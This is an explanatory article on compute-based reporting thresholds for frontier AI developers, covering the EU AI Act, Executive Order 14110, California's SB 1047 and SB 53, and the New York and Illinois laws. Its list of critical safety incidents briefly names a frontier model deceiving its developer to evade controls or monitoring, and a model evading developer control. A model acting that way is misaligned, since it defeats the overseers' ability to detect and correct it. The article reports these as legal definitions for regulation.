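# Reporting thresholds for frontier AI developers and the deployed AI they leave out

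## What a reporting threshold is

A reporting threshold is a rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value to decide who must report to a government or the public. For AI, the quantity has usually been training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26 (Sexton, 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way). Some of California's duties also depend on company revenue. Very few organisations train models on that scale, while hospitals, lenders, employers and public agencies use AI every day without training any.

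### Reporting duties

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to disclose specified information to a specified recipient. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating advanced AI, mentions the public and civil society as possible recipients alongside regulators. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) sort the information into details of how a company builds a model and where people use it, evidence of risks and harms (including near misses), and the steps the company takes against them. They would give the development details only to government, because they are commercially sensitive, and share the rest with other developers and outside experts. They expect reporting to raise awareness of risks, push companies towards safer practice, and help policymakers understand the technology well enough to regulate it sensibly.

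Some reports describe a model at its release and others follow an accident, and California's law requires both. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online collection of AI laws, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally at the time.

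Reporting is easy to confuse with heavier kinds of regulation, such as licensing, testing duties and liability. Under a licensing scheme, a company needs permission before it may train or sell a model, whereas a company that only has to report can proceed once it has filed. A testing duty requires someone to examine the model and produce information that may not yet exist, while a reporting duty can be limited to what the company already knows. Liability determines who pays for harm, usually after it has happened and often in court, and a company that has filed every report on time may still have to pay.

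Actual laws combine notification with other duties. A company whose model passes the EU's compute threshold must notify the European Commission, but it must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for separating these steps. They would use the threshold as a first filter to bring a model to the regulator's notice and trigger closer study. They argue that safeguards should then generally depend on the results of that study rather than on the number of operations used in training.

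### Thresholds in other fields

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of thresholds in AI policy. It was written by a working group that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for advice in September 2024. The report defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule" under which anyone who exceeds a set value on some quantity of interest receives more regulatory scrutiny. It also lists four things that the designers of an incident reporting system must specify: which events count, what information a report contains, who has to file one, and who receives it. A threshold is one way to decide who has to file.

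Rules of this form are common outside AI. American banks with at least $250 billion in assets count as "systemically important", and the Federal Reserve supervises them more closely than it does smaller banks. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union have extra duties under its Digital Services Act. American workplaces with at most ten employees, by contrast, are partly exempt from keeping logs of work injuries, and businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from some federal record-keeping rules on wages and hours.

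The bank and platform rules single out a few large organisations for special attention, while the rules on injury logs and wage records exempt many small ones from paperwork. AI thresholds do some of both. The legislature's purpose matters because a threshold that sensibly exempts start-ups may not be a good way to identify danger.

A threshold can also trigger a requirement other than a report. Under one programme of the American Clean Air Act, a chemical plant needs a permit if it could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. For most other kinds of facility, the figure is 250 tons. The rule has the same form as the one for banks, but the consequence is closer to licensing.

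All such thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. A bank with $249 billion in assets is hardly safer than one with $251 billion. Bommasani and colleagues write that most risks vary continuously while thresholds divide sharply, and that regulators have to use what they can measure, even where it tracks the risk only loosely. When a regulator counts employees to decide which workplaces must keep an injury log, the count and the log at least concern the same workplace. With AI, the organisation whose computers trained the model is often far from the place where someone could get hurt.

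### The laboratory, the software firm and the hospital

Suppose a laboratory trains a large language model on text from many sources. A software firm pays for access to the model and builds a product that drafts doctors' notes from the audio of consultations. A hospital buys the product, and its doctors use it with patients.

The laboratory's model is a foundation model, meaning it was trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. California's legal definition requires a broad data set, a design for general output, and adaptability to a wide range of distinctive tasks. European law has a similar category called "general-purpose AI model". A large amount of training compute is not enough to put a model in this category. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model that took 10^24 operations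 to train but does not count as general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. If the software firm had built its product on a model like this, no general-purpose model would have been involved.

"Frontier model" ordinarily means one of the most capable models of its time, so the list changes every few months; Sexton counted seven in May 2026. California's law instead defines it as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how capable it is. A model can therefore remain a frontier model in law long after better ones have overtaken it. The law requires more disclosure from "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

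The laboratory is the model's developer. Under European law, it would be the provider of the model, and the software firm would normally be the provider of the separate AI system that doctors see on their screens. The hospital is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, whether or not it built the system. In California's statute, however, "deploy" means making a frontier model available to others, as the laboratory does. A reader who takes the word in its everyday sense could easily think the California law covers hospitals.

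### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication. This total is easy to confuse with the speed that chip makers advertise, which is the number of operations per second, because both are very large numbers of "FLOP". Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching the European threshold in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips running at top speed.

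A developer can estimate the total from its hardware. The Commission's formula multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed actually achieved. Outsiders seldom know these figures. They more often start from the model itself, and need only two numbers: its parameters, which are the adjustable values inside it, and its training tokens, the words and pieces of words it processes during training. For language models of the standard design, the estimate is

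training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The model first multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Training then requires a second pass, backwards through the model, to work out how to adjust the parameters. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, explains that this pass takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter, because the computer has to calculate the effect of changes in both the parameters and the inputs. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, their work on how performance improves with size. They left out the computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, since it was small for the models they studied.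 *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on such scaling, includes that computation and keeps the factor of 6.

Here is the calculation for three dense models of different sizes. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California, New York)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
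| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The middle row is close to a real case. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the formula's result. The bottom row is also realistic now. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of that report, says the largest training runs probably exceeded 10^26 operations in 2025.

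Because the estimate multiplies parameters by training tokens, neither number alone determines whether a model crosses a threshold. If the trillion-parameter model were trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, the total would drop to 9 × 10^25, below the American threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross the European threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

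Many newer models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only some of the parameters are used for any given token, and the formula should count only those. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

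Which operations to count is also open to some argument. The Commission counts work that adds to a model's abilities before release, including later fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour) and the generation of private artificial training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission does not count safety tests or failed experiments. California's total also includes fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would have counted only the main training run, arguing that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent and that companies repeat it too often to keep measuring it. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent. An error of that size would not move any of the three models in the table across the European threshold, but it could bring the largest one back under the American threshold.

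The software firm might also fine-tune the laboratory's model on medical language. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a firm becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which by the same formula means training on another 5 trillion tokens. No maker of software for clinical notes is likely to come near that, and the Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present. So the firm can change how the model behaves in the consulting room without taking on the duties of the model's provider.

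The laboratory is above both thresholds if the product runs on the trillion-parameter model and below both if it runs on the 70-billion-parameter model, although in Europe lighter documentation duties start from around 10^23 operations. The thresholds don't apply to the software firm or the hospital, because neither has trained such a model, and whatever they must report comes from other laws. Yet a wrong dose in the drafted notes is equally dangerous to the patient whichever model the product runs on. This raises the question of whether the size of the model, the size of the firm, or the use of the AI should decide who reports.

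## How the figures 10^25 and 10^26 were chosen

The United States set the first of these thresholds and based it on the size of the model. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These models could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety, such as by making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. A company may not know whether an unfinished model will fit that description, but it can estimate the training compute before training starts.

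### Executive Order 14110

The order, whose text appears in the Federal Register (2023), set three figures:

- more than 10^26 operations for any model;
- more than 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences;
- 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster, meaning a group of machines in one data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second.

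The cluster threshold was a speed of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, it would need about a month. The threshold therefore covered roughly anyone with enough hardware to train a reportable model in a month, although the order does not contain this explanation.

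Companies above the model thresholds had to report their training plans, who held the finished model's parameters, how they protected both against theft, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws. Cluster owners had to report the location and computing power of their machines. The order did not require red-team tests, but Heim and Koessler argue that it pushed companies to run them, since a developer with no results to report would look irresponsible.

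The legal basis for the reporting duty was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make sure American industry can supply the country's defence. The act was convenient because it expressly allows the government to demand information from companies for studies of industrial capacity. Relying on it also meant that the duty had to serve national defence.

The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. The three figures applied only until the Secretary defined those conditions.

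The order does not explain why the threshold was set at 10^26, but officials gave reporters some reasons. CIO Dive reported that, according to a senior official, the threshold would not cover any system then on the market and was meant for the next generation of models. An official also said that it would not cover systems trained by graduate students or even professors, according to MeriTalk's *White House Acting Aggressively to Fulfill AI EO*. These statements explain why the figure was high, but not why it was 10^26 rather than, say, 5 × 10^25. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the figure arbitrary.

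Others tried to infer the political reasons for the figure. In the discussion around *On the Executive Order*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one view was that 10^26 was extremely high for a duty that only involved reporting. Another was that a much lower figure would have immediately affected firms beyond the major laboratories, provoked a bad reaction and been very hard to sell to the administration. This second view is plausible, but it was an outsider's guess, and the person who offered it acknowledged that it might be wrong.

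The biological figure, 10^23, is harder to explain. Officials' remarks about future models do not fit it, because one existing model already had an estimated training compute above that level by July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler. They note that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a common threshold would miss them. But they were unsure that a compute threshold made sense in biology, because there was less evidence that more compute reliably produces a more capable biological model, and many more organisations could afford to reach the lower figure.

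### Three places to draw the line

Heim and Koessler describe the choice of a figure relative to the frontier, the range of compute used for the most advanced models of the day. In 2024 they put the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 operations.

A threshold above the frontier covers only future models, whose abilities are the hardest to predict. A government learns about them early and has few companies to deal with, but it may miss a dangerous model that already exists. A threshold at the frontier also lets a government check what companies say about the safety of their best current models, some of which may already show warning signs. A threshold below the frontier gives a wide margin of safety, but it also covers developers whose models may turn out to be harmless, and the regulator has to read all their reports.

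The American order set its general threshold above the frontier, which matches officials' statements that they were aiming at models that did not yet exist.

### The Commerce Department's survey and proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began with a mandatory survey. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, it sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The Bureau later called this a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

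That September the bureau proposed regular reporting in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Any American person or organisation conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, or planning one within six months, would email a notice to the bureau each quarter. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to supply anything missing and seven days to clarify anything unclear. A developer that stopped such work would have to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters.

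The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for models without a new argument and left biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. It kept the usual way of counting operations, and cluster owners would not count the higher speeds that chips can reach by skipping zeros.

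Commerce's reasons were mostly military. Makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were starting to use AI, and the government wanted to know which American companies could supply advanced models, whether those models were reliable enough for defence work, and whether an enemy could steal or misuse them. The department argued that the rule would spare small businesses because its threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" and it expected to cover no more than 15 companies. The proposal's definition of "company" was wide enough to include universities, which fell outside the rule only because they could not afford the compute.

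President Donald Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office, in January 2025. Commerce never issued a final rule, so the quarterly notices did not begin. The pilot survey is the only collection known to have taken place, and the Defense Production Act keeps the answers confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Revoking the order did not repeal the act, so the government kept its general power to survey industry.

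Federal policy later took other forms. In May 2026, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the Commerce Department had made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models. Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June, identifies the models it covers through classified benchmarking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This is a capability threshold, based on how a model performs in tests.

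### The European Union's lower figure

European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, about six weeks after Biden's order. Crossing the threshold in the American order was enough to create a duty to report, whereas crossing the European threshold of 10^25 creates a presumption that the developer can try to rebut.

Under the act, as Heim and Koessler explain, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Capabilities are difficult to measure, so the act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may then argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, and if it succeeds, the additional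 duties do not apply.

The Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk. The act's criteria include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union, for instance, counts as having a high impact on the market.

The Commission may change the figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. It has to consider technical developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler think this wording mixes up two effects. With better algorithms, a developer can get a more capable model from the same number of operations, which may be a reason to lower the threshold. Better hardware makes each operation cheaper but does not change what a model trained with 10^25 operations can do. It mainly lets more companies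 reach the threshold, which might be a reason to raise it.

The negotiators do not appear to have published their reasons for choosing a lower figure than the Americans. The best evidence is the act's reference to "the most advanced" models. Heim and Koessler infer from this phrase that the legislators wanted a threshold at the frontier. The models of the time fit this reading. By July 2024 one model available in Europe, Inflection-2, had an officially reported compute figure above 10^25, and outside estimates placed GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above it too. However, this does not show that anyone chose 10^25 in order to include those particular models.

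Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that a training run would cost $10.4 million at the European threshold of 10^25 operations and $104 million at the American threshold of 10^26. He assumed that an H100, then Nvidia's latest chip, would perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at full speed and achieve 40 percent of that in training. One chip would then perform 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^25 operations would take about 3.5 million chip-hours and cost $6.9 million at $2 an hour. Clark added 50 percent for failed runs and other problems to reach $10.4 million.

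Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, while many had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French developer Mistral. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. His calculation concerned the consequences of the figure and is not evidence that the negotiators reasoned in terms of cost. California's legislators, however, included a sum of money in their test.

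### California's cost test

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 covered a model only if it passed the federal threshold of 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The developer would calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. The bill's definition of a computing cluster repeated the figures in Biden's order, 100 gigabits a second and 10^20 operations a second.

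The bill's supporters used the cost test to answer the charge that the bill would hurt small companies. In *SB 1047* (2024), its June analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the requirements were not onerous, first because they applied only to models costing over $100 million. It also said that the compute figure was roughly ten times what any existing model had used. SB 1047 therefore set its compute threshold above the level of any existing model, as the federal order had.

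Clark's figures show that the two tests were close together. Before allowing for failed runs, 10^26 operations would cost about $69 million on H100 chips at his discounted price and $119 million on the older A100. On H100s, the cost would reach $100 million at about $2.88 per chip-hour. Below that price, a model could be trained with more than 10^26 operations and still fall outside the bill. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would determine which models the bill covered, and the compute needed to meet the cost threshold would keep rising.

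The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recognized that the compute figure might prove too high or too low. Better data and designs might make a model trained with 10^25 operations capable of causing great harm. Models trained with 10^26 might also turn out to be harmless, and there would be little point in testing them all rigorously once other models had been trained with a thousand times as much compute. The committee's amendments let a new state body change the compute figure from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million figure.

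The committee was more doubtful about the bill's figure for fine-tuning. A firm that fine-tuned a covered model would take over responsibility for it only after using 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the main threshold. Yet OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens by the committee's estimate. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

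Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected to selecting models by size and cost, which he said could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. On that view, the hospital's use of note-taking software would matter more than the number of operations used to train the underlying model.

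### The bargaining over SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the cost test without adding a test of use. In early July 2025 it covered any developer that had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. By then the governor's working group had advised using compute only as a first filter, if at all. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, cites that advice and describes an amendment adding annual revenue of more than $100 million as a second condition.

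The committee said the revenue condition was meant to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. The committee took the figure from Anthropic, which had mentioned it nine days earlier in a proposal for transparency rules. The bill was likely to cover Anthropic, which later supported it. A revenue condition can only remove developers from the group already selected by compute, so it addresses the complaint about burdens on small firms but not Newsom's worry that a small model could be dangerous.

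In September the legislature raised the figure to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) lists this increase, a lower maximum penalty and the removal of independent audits among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Several business groups, including the Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill or demanded amendments. The analysis does not identify which of them asked for the higher figure or explain why the legislature chose $500 million.

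The September amendments also created lighter duties for developers that pass the compute test but not the revenue test. The comparison below shows how each successive version applies to three hypothetical companies that have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Annual revenue | Early July: compute only | After the July amendment: $100 million | September: $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
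| $50 million | Full duties | No duties | Lighter duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| $2 billion | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

The final deal was easier on the middle company but again covered the smallest one. Amendments between July and September had also weakened some of the requirements that made up the "full duties".

The July bill let California's Attorney General redefine a "large developer" from 2027 onwards, and the new definition could use model capabilities or financial resources as well as compute. But if smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, seemed to pose a catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could only report this to the legislature and propose a response. The September version also removed the Attorney General's power to change the definition. Instead, the state's Department of Technology recommends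 changes to the definitions each year, and the legislature decides whether to pass them.

The think tank LawAI had warned about this kind of provision before the bill took its final form. Its *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" and argued that a law without it would soon cover the wrong systems. California can still update its thresholds, but each change now needs a majority in both houses and the governor's signature. An elected legislature arguably ought to decide who bears a new legal duty, but it is slower than an official with rule-making power, and companies that opposed the original bill can oppose every revision.

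### The same figure on a moving frontier

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order, but the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold just above the frontier in October 2023 would be in the middle of the frontier range by the summer of 2025. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations that year.

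| Rule | Compute figure | Position at the time | Who could change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Above the frontier | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act (agreed 2023) | 10^25 | At the frontier | European Commission |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 | Above the frontier | A state body, from 2027 |
| SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | At the frontier | The legislature |

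None of these legislators intended to set a threshold below the frontier, but the EU's is now below it, because the figure is still 10^25 and the largest models use more than ten times as much compute. Heim and Koessler read the act as requiring the Commission to raise the figure, since "the most advanced" models are now different ones. They argue that if the legislators had meant the most advanced models of 2023 or 2024, they would have named a date. A reader who cares more about how dangerous a model is than how it ranks against others could reply that it does not become safer when a competitor trains a larger one.

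Legislators could have avoided the drift with a threshold that adjusts automatically. Heim and Koessler mention one set at a tenth of the compute of the largest existing model. Such a threshold would stay near the frontier without any vote, but a developer's duties would depend on how much compute its competitors used, which it might not know. Every rule in the table uses a fixed number instead. In California, the first official advice on whether to change that number is due by 1 January 2027.

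## Who must report today, and what

As of December 2026, developers of the largest AI models are legally required to report in California and the European Union. New York and Illinois have passed laws that closely follow California's, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government relies on a voluntary arrangement. The other measures in Washington and Sacramento are still proposals.

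### California's two tiers

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Some of its duties fall on every frontier developer, meaning any developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Others fall only on large frontier developers, which also have revenue above $500 million.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. AGORA's copy of the statute lists seven items for this report, none of which concerns danger: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer can include these items in a "model card" or "system card", the technical description that companies often publish with a new model. Every frontier developer must also report critical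 safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to the transparency report, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose such a risk, what it does if they could, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) from theft. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

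California leaves each company to choose its own tests and safeguards, then penalises it for failing to follow them. This suits a field in which methods change quickly, but a company that promises little in its framework has few commitments it can be penalised for breaking.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, which the public does not see, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A model can do damage before its release if, for example, the company lets it write and run code on the company's systems. The summaries are due every three months, but a developer can switch to another "reasonable" schedule simply by informing the Office in writing.

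Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Developers can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they remove, and keep the full version for five years. From 1 January 2027, the Office will send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

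The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from a large frontier developer. A smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but does not face this penalty. The act also protects employees who assess these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

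How much California learns from incident reports depends on the definition of a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

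A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

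These conditions exclude some events that would alarm most people in the field. The theft of a frontier model's weights, for example, is not a critical safety incident if no one is hurt. Of the four kinds of incident, only deception by a model requires no actual harm.

They also exclude ordinary harm to customers. Suppose a bank uses a large frontier developer's model to screen loan applications. The model misreads a payslip and records half the applicant's actual income, so the bank refuses her a mortgage she could have afforded. No one has tampered with the weights or been injured, and the model has neither escaped control nor deceived its developer. Refusing a loan is also not one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. The developer therefore has nothing to report, even if the bank tells it what went wrong. The bank has no duty under SB 53 because it has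 not trained a frontier model.

The answer would be the same if the error affected 100,000 applicants. Even if software for drafting doctors' notes recorded a wrong dose and the patient died, the developer of the underlying model would have to report only if the mistake amounted to "loss of control". The statute does not define that term, which does not obviously cover a transcription error.

### New York and Illinois

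Many summaries of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act describe the bill the legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 but negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with one that adopts California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word, so the refused mortgage would not be reportable in New York either.

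New York allows much less time for incident reports. A frontier developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both states require a developer to inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York also requires a kind of registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's business names, addresses and contact people and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. The company must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The state must publish a list of the large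 frontier developers that have filed, which SB 53 does not provide for.

Reports under New York's RAISE Act go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That department also supervises banks and insurers, but the act does not require them to report anything about the AI they use. The new office can add reporting requirements for frontier developers by regulation, without another vote in the legislature. Penalties for large developers reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act exempts accredited New York universities when they do academic research.

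The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third comprehensive state law on the same template. Developers must report critical safety incidents to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General. The deadlines are the same as New York's, 72 hours in general and 24 hours for the most urgent cases, as the sponsor's office confirmed after the signing (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

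The main addition in Illinois is a compulsory independent audit of large frontier developers. Under an earlier version of the bill, which the Illinois General Assembly published before final passage, an outside auditor would check once a year whether the company had substantially complied with its duties on frameworks and transparency. The auditor and the company could not have a financial interest in each other, and payment could not depend on the result. The company would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. California requires a framework to describe how the company uses outside assessors, but does not require the company to hire anyone to check that it follows the framework.

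The audits begin in 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The earlier version of the bill would also have delayed the published frameworks until 2028. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and the maximum penalties match New York's.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to firms that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of openly released models are exempt from some of these duties. The rules have applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply.

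The provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing 10^25 operations or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

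The act doesn't say how many days companies have to report, but a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 does. Companies that sign it promise a first report within two days of learning about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They also send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They have to publish summaries of these documents only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may see less than in California.

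The EU defines a "serious incident" much more broadly than California defines a critical safety incident. The EU definition includes the death of one person, serious harm to one person's health, and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The refused mortgage might qualify if the model had marked the applicant down because of her ethnic origin instead of misreading her payslip. But the developer would first have to learn of the case and connect it to its model, and a company that sells access to a model seldom sees the decisions a bank makes with it.

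The four regimes compare as follows:

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Since August 2025 |
| Trigger | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | 10^25 operations (rebuttable), or a decision by the Commission |
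| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| What developers publish | Transparency report; framework if large | Same as California | Same as California, plus audit findings | Summary of training data |
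| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If a developer discovered a critical safety incident at nine o'clock on Monday 1 March 2027, and no one was in imminent danger, its reports to New York and Illinois would be due by nine on Thursday, and its report to California by 16 March. A company that operates in all three states will probably prepare one report to meet the shortest deadline, so California may receive it before its own deadline without changing its law.

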